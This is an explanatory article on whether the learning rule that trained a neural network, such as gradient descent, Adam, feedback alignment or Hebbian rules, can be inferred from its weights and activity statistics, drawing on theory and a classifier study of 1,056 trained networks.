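# Can the learning rule that trained a neural network be identified from the network's statistics?

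## What a learning rule is, and what it would mean to identify one

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The number of layers, their widths and the connections between them make up the network's architecture. The builder chooses the architecture and also a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are for a given task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes the loss and changes every weight a little.

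The learning rule is the procedure that computes those changes. Engineers choose the rule that trains their network, but neuroscientists don't know which rule a brain uses. This is largely why researchers have asked whether one can infer the rule from a network's weights and activity alone. Such an inference would have to rely on differences between the rules, so it helps to have them written down.

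### From an error to a weight change

Put all the weights into one long vector $w$, and let $L(w)$ be the loss. The gradient $g_t = \nabla L(w_t)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight rises a little. Plain gradient descent steps the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step uses only a small batch of examples, so $g_t$ is a noisy estimate that depends on the order of the data. This is why the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

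Computing the gradient is the job of backpropagation, and a very small network is enough to show how it works. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, used one with an input $x$, a hidden layer $h = W_0 x$ and an output $y = W h$. If the target is $y^*$, the error is $e = y^* - y$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} e^T e$. Gradient descent then makes these changes:

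$$\Delta W = \eta\, e\, h^T, \qquad \Delta W_0 = \eta\, (W^T e)\, x^T$$

The output weights $W$ are easy to correct because they feed directly into the output, where the error is measured. Correcting the hidden weights $W_0$ requires knowing how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, which the term $W^T e$ provides. $W^T$ is the transpose of $W$, the same numbers with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it sends the output errors backwards through the connections that produced them.

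Stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGDM) keeps this gradient and smooths it over steps:

$$u_t = \mu\, u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, u_t$$

With the common setting $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient that stays the same from step to step builds up to ten times its own size, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A gradient that flips sign at every step shrinks to about half. So momentum changes the direction of the step, turning it towards whatever successive batches agree on, and changes its length as well. (Nesterov's variant measures the gradient slightly ahead, at the point to which the accumulated step is about to carry the weights.)

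Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

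All of these operations apply to each weight separately. The default settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Both averages start at zero, which would make them too small early on, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta^t$ to correct for this. Multiplying every gradient by a constant scales the numerator and the square root in the denominator by the same factor, so the step doesn't change. A weight whose gradient is steadily 100 and a weight whose gradient is steadily 0.01 both move by about 0.001 per step, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first ten thousand times as far. On the first step the corrected ratio is $g/|g|$, so (ignoring $\epsilon$) every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\eta$. An observer who could see the weights just before and just after that step would recognise Adam at once. Nobody can observe a brain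 that way, but the example makes it plausible that learning rules leave traces.

Adam scales each weight's step by a different factor, which changes the direction of the network's whole update vector. The usual description of Adam as a change to step size is therefore slightly imprecise for the network as a whole, though it is correct for any single weight, because the sign of that weight's step still comes from the smoothed gradient.

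### Weight transport and the rules that avoid it

SGDM and Adam both start from the true gradient, so both need $W^T$. This is easy on a computer, where the program reads the same stored weights in the other direction. It is a serious difficulty in a brain, because a chemical synapse carries signals only one way. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* explains that if neuron $a$ connects to neuron $b$ with some strength, backpropagation needs a return connection from $b$ to $a$ of the same strength, which must change whenever learning changes the forward one. This is the weight transport problem, and it goes back to a 1987 paper by Stephen Grossberg. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues, 2020) notes that no known neural mechanism couples distant synapses instantaneously in this way.

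Feedback alignment (FA), the proposal of Lillicrap and colleagues, simply drops the requirement. It leaves the update of the output weights alone and replaces $W^T$ in the other update with a matrix $B$ of random numbers that never change:

$$\Delta W_0 = \eta\, (B e)\, x^T$$

FA changes the route by which errors travel back, and therefore the direction of the step. Surprisingly, it still works. Lillicrap and colleagues give the condition that, on average, $e^T W B e > 0$, which means that the signal $Be$ points within 90 degrees of the signal $W^T e$ that backpropagation would have sent. In their simulations, the angle starts at about 90 degrees, where the feedback is useless, and then shrinks. Since $B$ is fixed, the angle must shrink because the forward weights change.

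A rough calculation shows why they move the right way. If both weight matrices start near zero and the same input is presented twice, the first update adds $\eta B e x^T$ to $W_0$, so the hidden activity on the second presentation is about $\eta |x|^2 B e$. The output weights $W$ then change by $\eta e h^T$, which is about $\eta^2 |x|^2\, e e^T B^T$. $W$ therefore gains a component of $B^T$, and substituting that component into the condition gives $\eta^2 |x|^2 |e|^2 |Be|^2$, which cannot be negative.

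Feedback alignment (FA) reached 2.1% error on handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation, but it does much worse in deep networks on hard tasks. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2026) still gives this limitation as one reason to look for alternatives.

How the error is sent back through a network and how the step size is set are separate choices, so a single network can differ from plain gradient descent in both. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) trained classifiers to tell learning rules apart, and its "FA" (feedback alignment) networks fed the random-feedback signal into Adam. A label such as "FA" may therefore cover more than one difference from plain gradient descent.

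There is an older family of rules with no error signal in it at all. Hebb's rule, after a proposal that the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949, strengthens the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ when both are active; with firing rates $\nu_j$ and $\nu_i$ and a positive constant $k$, Gerstner, in *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity*, writes its simplest form as

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = k\, \nu_i \nu_j$$

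Weights under this rule grow without limit if the same stimulus keeps coming. Oja's rule subtracts a term that holds them back, so that (for a linear neuron) the squares of a neuron's incoming weights settle at a sum of one:

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = k\, (\nu_i \nu_j - w_{ij}\, \nu_i^2)$$

Both rules are local, meaning they use only what is available at the synapse, and this is most of their appeal to biologists. Their weakness is that they change a synapse without regard to its effects further downstream, and nobody has used rules of this kind to train large networks well on hard tasks.

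Information alignment (IA), a rule from Kunin and colleagues, uses Hebb's and Oja's ideas to repair the feedback path. The forward weights learn from errors, as in FA, but the backward weights now learn too. For a layer with input $x_l$, output $x_{l+1}$ and backward weights $B_l$, the backward weights descend the gradient of

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_l \Big( -\alpha\, x_l^T B_l\, x_{l+1} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\, |B_l|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\, |B_l\, x_{l+1}|^2 \Big)$$

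which gives, with $\eta_B$ as the backward learning rate,

$$\Delta B_l = \eta_B \big( \alpha\, x_l x_{l+1}^T - \beta B_l - \gamma\, B_l\, x_{l+1} x_{l+1}^T \big)$$

The $\alpha$ term is Hebb's rule applied to the backward connection. The $\beta$ term makes unused weights decay. The $\gamma$ term, which Kunin and colleagues derive using Oja's argument, restrains weight growth more strongly when the layer is more active. For a linear layer with $\alpha = \gamma$, following this gradient trains $B_l$ to reconstruct the layer's input from its output, with a penalty on large weights. At every critical point of this problem, the forward and backward weights are transposes of each other, so $B_l$ tends towards $W_l^T$ without copying the forward weights. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) trained with IA ranked the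 correct label first 67.93% of the time, compared with 70.06% for backpropagation.

If $B_l$ equals $W_l^T$ in every layer, the forward updates under IA are exactly those of gradient descent. To the extent that alignment succeeds, the forward updates late in training therefore look like backpropagation, and the evidence for identifying the rule is found earlier in training or in the backward weights.

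Researchers keep proposing new learning rules. In the 2026 proposal of Gierlich and colleagues, synapses compare the timing of spikes. When the connection from $i$ to $j$ is stronger than the one from $j$ to $i$, neuron $j$ responds faster than $i$ does, and a synapse can use that difference to bring the two strengths closer together. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* models a cortex with one set of weights for representations and another for errors. Researchers now judge such proposals mainly by whether the mechanism seems biologically possible and how well artificial networks perform with it. An article from the Stanford AI Lab on the classifier work argues that neither criterion will settle which proposal is right, and that researchers need to know which measurements would count against a given rule.

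### The question, and three strengths of answer

Let $R$ be the learning rule and $z$ be everything else that shaped the network: its architecture, its loss, the order of its data, its starting weights, and settings such as $\eta$. Together, $R$ and $z$ determine the course of training, apart from any randomness in the rule. An observer measures some observable, perhaps the weights or the activations, and usually reduces it to aggregate statistics such as the median weight in a layer. Repeating the measurement at several points in training gives a trajectory for each statistic. Let $O$ be all of these measurements. The question is what $R$ was, given $O$ but not $z$.

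If $z$ were known, the problem would be fairly easy, because one could rerun the training under each candidate rule and see which run matches. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) compares several Hebbian rules in one network of 100 units on the same 60 patterns, and the plotted weights follow visibly different paths. The plain Hebbian rule sets a weight to the fraction of patterns in which both units are active, which is never negative. The covariance rule subtracts the fraction expected by chance, so it produces a negative weight wherever two units are active together less often than chance. One negative weight is therefore enough to rule out the plain Hebbian rule here, but only because the network's starting weights are known. If the weights had started out random, with some of them negative, a negative weight would be little evidence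 against the rule.

When $z$ is unknown, one has to average over it:

$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(R) \sum_z P(O \mid R, z)\, P(z)$$

Two rules are separable to the extent that the observations they produce, across all plausible values of $z$, do not overlap. Separability therefore depends on which values count as plausible. Someone who has only observed rules in image classifiers has little basis for saying what those rules do in a network that learns speech. Some facts also cannot be identified however much one measures. For example, doubling the loss and halving $\eta$ leaves every step of plain gradient descent unchanged, so the weights alone cannot determine either $\eta$ or the scale of the loss.

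"Identifying the learning rule" can mean three things of rising difficulty, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest form of identification is choosing the right rule from a list that contains it. This requires only that the listed rules differ in some way that persists as $z$ varies. Nayebi and colleagues make this kind of claim in their classifier study, which has four rules on the list and a chance score of 25%.

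Detecting that none of the listed rules fits takes more than comparing them. The probabilities in the formula above sum to one over the listed rules, so a comparison may heavily favour one rule even when all of them are wrong. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish only SGDM, Adam, FA and IA will still return one of those four names for a network trained by Oja's rule. Rejecting the whole list requires an absolute standard of fit, which in turn requires some idea of everything the listed rules could have produced in architectures and on tasks that the observer has never seen. This matters a great deal for neuroscience, because the brain's rule may not be among those anyone has proposed. Nayebi and colleagues describe the field's long-term goal as finding which proposal the data support, or signatures that reject them all.

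Hardest is to recover the form of a rule that nobody has written down. One cannot search over all possible procedures, so in practice this means choosing a broad family and estimating which member of it was at work. Gerstner sets out a natural family for local rules. The change in a weight is some function $F(w_{ij}; \nu_i, \nu_j)$ of the weight and the two firing rates, and one expands it in powers of the rates:

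$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = c_0 + c_1^{\text{post}} \nu_i + c_1^{\text{pre}} \nu_j + c_2^{\text{pre}} \nu_j^2 + c_2^{\text{post}} \nu_i^2 + c_2^{\text{corr}} \nu_i \nu_j + \dots$$

Each coefficient may depend on $w_{ij}$. In Hebb's rule only $c_2^{\text{corr}}$ is nonzero, and Oja's rule adds $c_2^{\text{post}} = -k\, w_{ij}$. Estimating the coefficients from data could therefore reveal a rule that has no name. But the family does not include FA, which changes a hidden weight according to an error sent back from the output, because $F$ does not take that error as an argument. Data from an FA network would still yield estimates for all six coefficients, but those estimates would describe a rule that the network never used.

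## What theory says a learning rule should leave in the weights

Large networks usually have more weights than the training data can pin down, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the learning rule determines which of them training reaches. If only one setting fit, every successful rule would end there, and the finished weights would hold no evidence about the rule. A problem with two weights is enough to show how the rule affects which solution training reaches.

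### One training example, three exact fits

Take a model with no hidden layer whose output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. It is trained on one example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. The weights start at (1, 1), so the first output is 3 and the error is 2. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits the example exactly.

Gradient descent on the squared error adds a multiple of the input vector (1, 2) at every step, so the total change is $c\,(1, 2)$ for some number $c$. The fit is exact when $(1 + c) + 2(1 + 2c) = 5$, which gives $c = 0.4$ and final weights of (1.4, 1.8).

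Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. It is an idealised form of Adam. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) notes that Adam becomes sign descent when both of its averaging constants are zero. Here both weights rise by the same amount $s$ until $3(1 + s) = 5$, which puts them at (1.667, 1.667). With a fixed step size, they would eventually jump back and forth across the line. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that sign descent converges on such a problem if the steps shrink to zero while their sum stays infinite. Full Adam, if it converges, ends at the same point in this example, because the two gradients are always in the ratio 1:2 and Adam divides out constant factors if we ignore its small $\epsilon$.

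Exponentiated gradient multiplies each positive weight by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is that weight's gradient, so it adds multiples of (1, 2) to the logarithms of the weights. Both logarithms start at zero, so the weights always have the form $(u, u^2)$. Solving $u + 2u^2 = 5$ gives weights of about (1.351, 1.825).

| Rule | Final weights | Change in weights | Ratio | Change in log weights | Ratio |
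|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.400, 1.800) | 0.400, 0.800 | 1:2 | 0.336, 0.588 | 1:1.75 |
| Sign descent | (1.667, 1.667) | 0.667, 0.667 | 1:1 | 0.511, 0.511 | 1:1 |
| Exponentiated gradient | (1.351, 1.825) | 0.351, 0.825 | 1:2.35 | 0.301, 0.601 | 1:2 |

An observer who knew the inputs and the starting weights could look for coordinates in which the changes are proportional to the inputs. For gradient descent these are the weights, and for exponentiated gradient their logarithms. Sign descent has no such coordinates, at least if the same function has to apply to every weight, because its two weights start equal and end equal even though their inputs differ.

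Different learning rules can end at the same weights. A momentum step is a sum of past gradients, which are all multiples of (1, 2), so SGDM also ends at (1.4, 1.8). On this problem, only the path the weights took could distinguish SGDM from plain gradient descent.

### Mirror descent

Gradient descent and exponentiated gradient belong to one family, mirror descent. Each member has a potential $\phi$, a strictly convex function of the weights, and takes its gradient steps in the coordinates $\nabla\phi(w)$, known as the dual coordinates:

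$$\nabla\phi(w_{t+1}) = \nabla\phi(w_t) - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t)$$

With $\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$, the dual coordinates are the weights themselves and the rule is gradient descent. With $\phi = \sum_i |w_i| \log |w_i|$, the negative entropy, the dual coordinates of positive weights are their logarithms plus a constant, and the rule is exponentiated gradient. The choice of $\phi$ sets the geometry, which determines how the size of a weight change is measured. A change from 0.1 to 0.2 is smaller than a change from 1 to 1.5 when measured in the weights themselves, but larger when measured in their logarithms.

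Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved where mirror descent ends in a linear model. Among all exact fits, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights $w_0$, as measured by the rule's own divergence:

$$D_\phi(w, w_0) = \phi(w) - \phi(w_0) - \nabla\phi(w_0)^T (w - w_0)$$

For gradient descent this is half the squared ordinary distance. As in the two-weight example, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the total change in dual coordinates is also such a combination, and only one exact fit has that property. The loss affects how fast the weights change but not their final values, provided its minimum lies at a single finite output. Squared error and the Huber loss (which grows linearly for big errors) therefore lead to the same weights. Step sizes and the order of the data don't affect the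 final weights either, as long as training reaches an exact fit.

Not every learning rule ends at the nearest fit under a distance of its own. Sign descent seems to do so in the example, since its endpoint makes the largest change to any single weight as small as possible. But Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample for steepest descent, the family in which each step is the best one of its length under some norm (a measure of length). With three weights, two training examples and the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm, the endpoint depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps missed the nearest fit. So outside mirror descent, settings that an observer may not know, such as the step size, can affect what the rule leaves in the weights.

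### The Gaussian test

An observer of a real network rarely knows its inputs, so looking for a 1:2 ratio is not an option. Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, replaced the ratio with a statistical signature. Suppose a linear model has $D$ weights and $N$ training examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$. Mirror descent then ends where

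$$\nabla\phi(w_\infty) = \nabla\phi(w_0) + X^T \lambda$$

and $\lambda_n$ is the total push from example $n$. In dual coordinates, the change in weight $i$ is $\sum_n \lambda_n x_{n,i}$, with one term for each example. Sums of many small and weakly related terms tend towards a Gaussian. The theorem is that these changes do become Gaussian as $D$ and $N$ grow, whatever the loss (again with a single finite minimum), and so the weight changes have a recognisable shape in the coordinates that belong to the rule.

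Most of the work in the proof concerns the pushes, because they have to make all the examples fit at once. To a first approximation,

$$\lambda \approx (X H X^T)^{-1} (y - X w_0)$$

where $y$ holds the targets and $H$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\phi''(w_{0,i})$. When there are far more weights than examples, the inputs of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and $X H X^T$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Each push is then roughly proportional to the error that the starting weights made on that example. These errors all depend on the same starting weights, so the terms of the sum are not independent. They are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables completes the proof.

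The assumptions are fairly demanding. The inputs must be bounded, with mean zero and correlations that fade quickly between distant inputs. The starting weights must be independent draws from one distribution, and the potential must treat each weight separately. $N$ must grow more slowly than about the fifth root of $D$, which is only about 16 for a million weights. The weights must also move little in dual coordinates compared with their starting size, because the proof replaces curves with straight lines. A deep network must behave like its linear approximation around the starting weights, which is plausible when it is being trained further on data similar to its earlier training data.

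To use the result, one transforms the weights from before and after learning with a candidate $\nabla\phi$, subtracts, and checks whether the histogram of differences is Gaussian. The wrong candidate multiplies each small change by a factor that depends on the weight's starting value. Under exponentiated gradient, for example, the untransformed change is about $w_0$ times a Gaussian number, so large weights change more than small ones and the pooled histogram is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians. The test's power therefore comes from the spread of the starting weights. If they were all equal, small changes would look Gaussian in every candidate's coordinates.

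Pogodin and colleagues tried this on image networks of four types, with 0.3 to 53.4 million weights. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on about $\sqrt{D}$ new images, far more than the theorem allows, using negative entropy, the 2-norm (gradient descent) or a 3-norm as the potential. In the right coordinates, the weight changes were close to Gaussian for all three. Negative entropy was always the best fit for networks fine-tuned with it and the worst for the others. The test was less reliable at distinguishing the 2-norm from the 3-norm. The 2-norm fitted slightly better for three EfficientNets and one CORnet that had been fine-tuned with the 3-norm. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned with a self-supervised loss, which uses no labels, gave much the same results, which supports the claim that the distribution of weight changes doesn't depend on the loss.

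Identifying a learning rule from trained weights requires knowing the weights before learning. Pogodin and colleagues used 1,961 volume measurements of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, as a stand-in for synaptic strength. On a log scale, the volumes form two overlapping Gaussians. The negative-entropy geometry reproduces this distribution if every synapse started at one of two values. The 3-norm geometry also reproduces it if half the synapses started at one value and the rest already followed a log-normal distribution (Gaussian on a log scale). Pogodin and colleagues still conclude that the data rule out the Euclidean geometry of gradient descent. That seems too strong for a single snapshot, since any geometry is compatible with a distribution that started close to its final shape and changed very little.

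Earlier recordings that tracked spines in rodent auditory cortex over time are better evidence. They showed multiplicative changes, as exponentiated gradient predicts, although the animals were not learning a set task. A weight that changed sign would be even simpler evidence, because it would rule out exponentiated gradient, which only multiplies weights by positive numbers. *Brain-like learning with exponentiated gradients* cites the fixed signs as support for the rule as a model of the brain, where synapses do not normally switch between exciting and inhibiting.

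### What a geometry leaves open

The Gaussian test identifies the potential but not how errors travelled back through the network. If the error signal of feedback alignment (FA) replaces the true gradient in the mirror descent update, the weight change is still a sum of many small terms, so it should still be Gaussian in the same coordinates. Pogodin and colleagues give this argument for such signals but no theorem. The test would then classify backpropagation with plain steps, SGDM and FA with plain steps all as Euclidean. Adam fits none of the candidate potentials, because its scaling depends on past gradients and not just on the current weight.

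Geometry can identify a learning rule only if we restrict which geometries are allowed. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) shows that a wide class of rules that improve some measure of performance can be rewritten as a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient of a suitable loss. For a single step, some such matrix maps the negative gradient to the step whenever the two are less than 90 degrees apart. FA usually meets that condition, so one could describe it as gradient descent in a geometry that keeps changing. The Gaussian test avoids this problem only because it considers just fixed potentials that act on each weight separately.

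How a model stores its weights can also make its learning rule ambiguous. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) discusses an objection to its own position, that rewriting a model's parameters might achieve whatever changing the optimizer achieves. Suppose a program stores each positive weight as $w = \theta^2$ and runs gradient descent on $\theta$. By the chain rule, $w$ then changes in proportion to $w$ times its gradient, which for small steps is exponentiated gradient. The two-weight problem would end at (1.351, 1.825) either way. Someone who sees only $w$ can't tell whether the program ran gradient descent on $\theta$ or exponentiated gradient on $w$, though anyone with the code could.

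### How current optimizers select solutions

Most recent theory concerns optimizers in practical use, especially Adam. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed, when the choice also affects what kind of solution a network finds. In one experiment, they trained a network with a single hidden layer on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, using SGD, AdamW (Adam with a separate step that shrinks every weight towards zero) or Shampoo (which rescales gradients with full matrices instead of one factor per weight). From identical starting weights, Shampoo produced hidden activity that occupied fewer dimensions, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. The experiment is small, and they present it as closer to a thought experiment than a method, but it suggests that an optimizer could leave a trace in activations as well as weights.

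*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a more precise account of how Adam differs from gradient descent. Consider a model that uses two matrices only through their product, $W = UV^T$. Rotating both by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves the product unchanged, because $(UQ)(VQ)^T = UV^T$. Gradient descent started from the rotated matrices produces the same $W$ at every step as it would from the originals. Under Adam, the rotated start generally leads to a different $W$, because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from squaring afterwards.

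Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. All nine fitted the measurements. The four that respect the symmetry (gradient descent, Shampoo, Muon and a version of Adam with one shared scaling factor) came closer to the hidden matrix than the five that rescale each entry separately. The worst run in the first group had a relative error of 0.313, and the best in the second had 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a hundredfold range of learning rates. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate factors with a shared one, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201, which suggests that the separate factors caused the higher error.

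The gap between Adam and gradient descent persists even when the steps are small. On four sets of real images, the distance between their solutions levelled off at hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. This is encouraging for identification, since a trace that depended on large steps would be easy to lose. However, symmetry alone does not determine the solution. Shampoo with a fixed damping setting did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes, and signum (sign descent with momentum) recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. A low-rank result would therefore be weak evidence against a rule that rescales each weight.

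Weight decay leaves a different kind of trace. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, start from earlier proofs that AdamW with decay strength $\lambda$, if it converges, ends with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$ in size. Roughly, each step can push a weight by about $\eta$ while the decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda|w|$, and the two balance at $1/\lambda$. Muon, which replaces the smoothed gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all 1, instead keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix below $1/\lambda$. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions.)

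For wide two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues show that the sets of exact fits allowed by the two bounds can be separate or overlap, depending on the data and the weight decay. If a network is in the overlap, we cannot tell from the bounds which optimizer trained it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a common setting, the AdamW bound is 10, so it will rarely rule out much.

With classification losses such as the logistic loss, the starting weights matter less. These losses never reach zero at finite weights, so on separable data the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with the closely related exponential loss, steepest descent tends towards the separator with the largest margin in the norm that defines its steps. The margin is the smallest value of $y_n\, w \cdot x_n$ over the examples, divided by the norm of $w$, with labels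 $y_n$ of plus or minus 1. This holds for any starting weights and any small enough step size. Gradient descent maximises the margin in the Euclidean norm. Sign descent, with steps scaled to the gradient, maximises it in the max norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight.

Adam's direction is less consistent. Earlier analyses found that Adam maximises the max-norm margin when each step uses all the examples. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably maximises the Euclidean margin instead, as gradient descent does. Signum maximises the max-norm margin at every batch size. *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that Adam's late behaviour differs significantly from sign descent's, that no single quantity describes Adam's implicit bias on every path, and that the margin it maximises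 depends on the path and the learning rate schedule. Sign descent is therefore a fair idealisation of Adam in the two-weight example, but it isn't reliable in general.

The learning rule can also affect what the network computes. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies two-layer networks trained to separate clusters of points. It finds that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam learns more varied features and a curved boundary.

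### Error routes in very wide networks

All of this concerns how a rule turns an error signal into a step. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, instead keep the steps plain and vary the error signal. They compare gradient descent, FA, direct feedback alignment (which sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through fixed random weights) and a Hebbian rule that weights each example by its squared error. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the output $f_\mu$ for example $\mu$ follows

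$$\frac{df_\mu}{dt} = \sum_\nu K_{\mu\nu}\, \Delta_\nu, \qquad K_{\mu\nu} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \tilde G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\nu}\, \Phi^{\ell}_{\mu\nu}$$

where $\Delta_\nu$ is the error on example $\nu$. $K_{\mu\nu}$ measures how much learning from example $\nu$ changes the output for example $\mu$, and it has one term per layer of weights. $\Phi^\ell$ is the similarity between the activations that the two examples produce in layer $\ell$. $\tilde G$ is the overlap between the true gradient signal for one example and the signal that the rule actually sends back for the other, and it is equal to 1 at the output.

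A constant $\gamma_0$ controls how much the hidden layers change during training. As it approaches zero, the network enters the "lazy" regime, in which the activations keep their initial values and $K$ never changes. Under gradient descent, every layer still contributes to $K$. Under FA with independent feedback weights, the random signal has no overlap with the true gradient, so only the output weights contribute. The same is true of direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule, so all three rules give the same outputs throughout training as learning only the output weights would. If FA's feedback weights start with correlation $\rho$ to the forward weights, a layer's contribution shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ for each step it is from the output, and at $\rho = 1$ FA coincides with gradient descent. Measuring outputs or activations could not distinguish those three rules from one another,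 or FA at $\rho = 1$ from gradient descent. The hidden weights still change in different ways, but by vanishingly small amounts.

With more feature learning the rules come apart. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve a two-layer linear network exactly. Let $H$ be how strongly the similarities between hidden activations line up with the targets, starting from 1, and let $y$ be the size of the targets. Gradient descent ends at $H = \sqrt{1 + \gamma_0^2 y^2}$. FA ends at $H = 1 + a^2$, where $a$ solves $\tfrac{1}{2}a^3 + (1+\rho)\,a = \gamma_0 y$. Putting numbers into these formulas gives:

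| $\gamma_0 y$ | Gradient descent | FA, independent feedback ($\rho = 0$) | FA, feedback aligned at the start ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.002 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 10.2 |

The rules produce almost the same results in the top row but very different ones in the bottom row. Oddly, feedback alignment changes the hidden layer more when its feedback weights start out unrelated to the forward weights. The Hebbian rule scales up the activity for each example separately and never aligns it with the targets.

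A single value of $H$ still doesn't identify the rule when $\gamma_0$ is unknown. Gradient descent reaches $H = 2.24$ at $\gamma_0 y = 2$, and FA with independent feedback reaches the same value at about $\gamma_0 y = 1.8$. Timing also matters, because some rules have identical loss curves early in training. In this model, FA with independent feedback starts out matching the Hebbian rule, and gradient descent starts out matching FA with aligned feedback. All four curves separate later.

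The two theories therefore work best on different networks. The Gaussian test relies on a linear approximation that holds only when training has moved the weights little, which is also when the error route is hardest to detect in the network's activity. The error route becomes detectable when the hidden layers have changed a great deal.

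## The classifier experiment on 1,056 trained networks

The theory so far covers linear models, networks whose weights barely change during training, and layers of infinite width. No comparable result covers an ordinary image network trained from random weights, so nobody can predict from theory which of its statistics will differ between learning rules. In 2020, Nayebi and colleagues tried to find these differences by experiment. They trained 1,056 networks with known rules, recorded summary statistics of each network during training, and then trained classifiers to identify the rule from those statistics.

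An article from the Stanford AI Lab explains why researchers start with artificial networks, where they know the true learning rule and can read every unit exactly. If they can't infer the rule there, they are very unlikely to infer it in a brain. But a method could succeed on artificial networks and still fail on brains.

### The networks

Nayebi and colleagues trained six architectures on each of three tasks and four smaller architectures on a fourth task, which makes 22 pairs of architecture and task. They trained each pair with three batch sizes (128, 256 and 512 examples per step), two seeds for the random starting weights and two seeds for the order of the data, or 12 settings in all. With four learning rules, the total is

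$$22 \times 12 \times 4 = 1{,}056$$

| Task | Architectures | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 2 AlexNets, 4 ResNets | 288 |
| ImageNet, without labels (SimCLR) | the same six | 288 |
| Recognising spoken words | the same six | 288 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 small networks | 192 |

The first task is to sort about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The second uses the same photographs without their labels. Its loss, SimCLR, is low when two altered copies of one photograph (cropped differently, say) produce similar outputs and copies of different photographs produce dissimilar ones. In the third task, the network receives a short sound clip as a picture-like array of frequencies over time and identifies which of 793 words is spoken over background noise, with one more category for clips without speech. CIFAR-10 is much easier, with 50,000 tiny photographs in ten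 categories.

The larger architectures are AlexNet and ResNet. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, was trained with and without a step that normalises neighbouring responses. ResNet was trained with 18 and 34 layers, in two versions each. Nayebi and colleagues chose tasks and architectures that earlier studies had found to produce activity resembling recordings from sensory brain areas, mostly in primates. The CIFAR-10 networks have only four or five layers, and the researchers suggest that these networks could stand in for a shallower visual system such as a mouse's.

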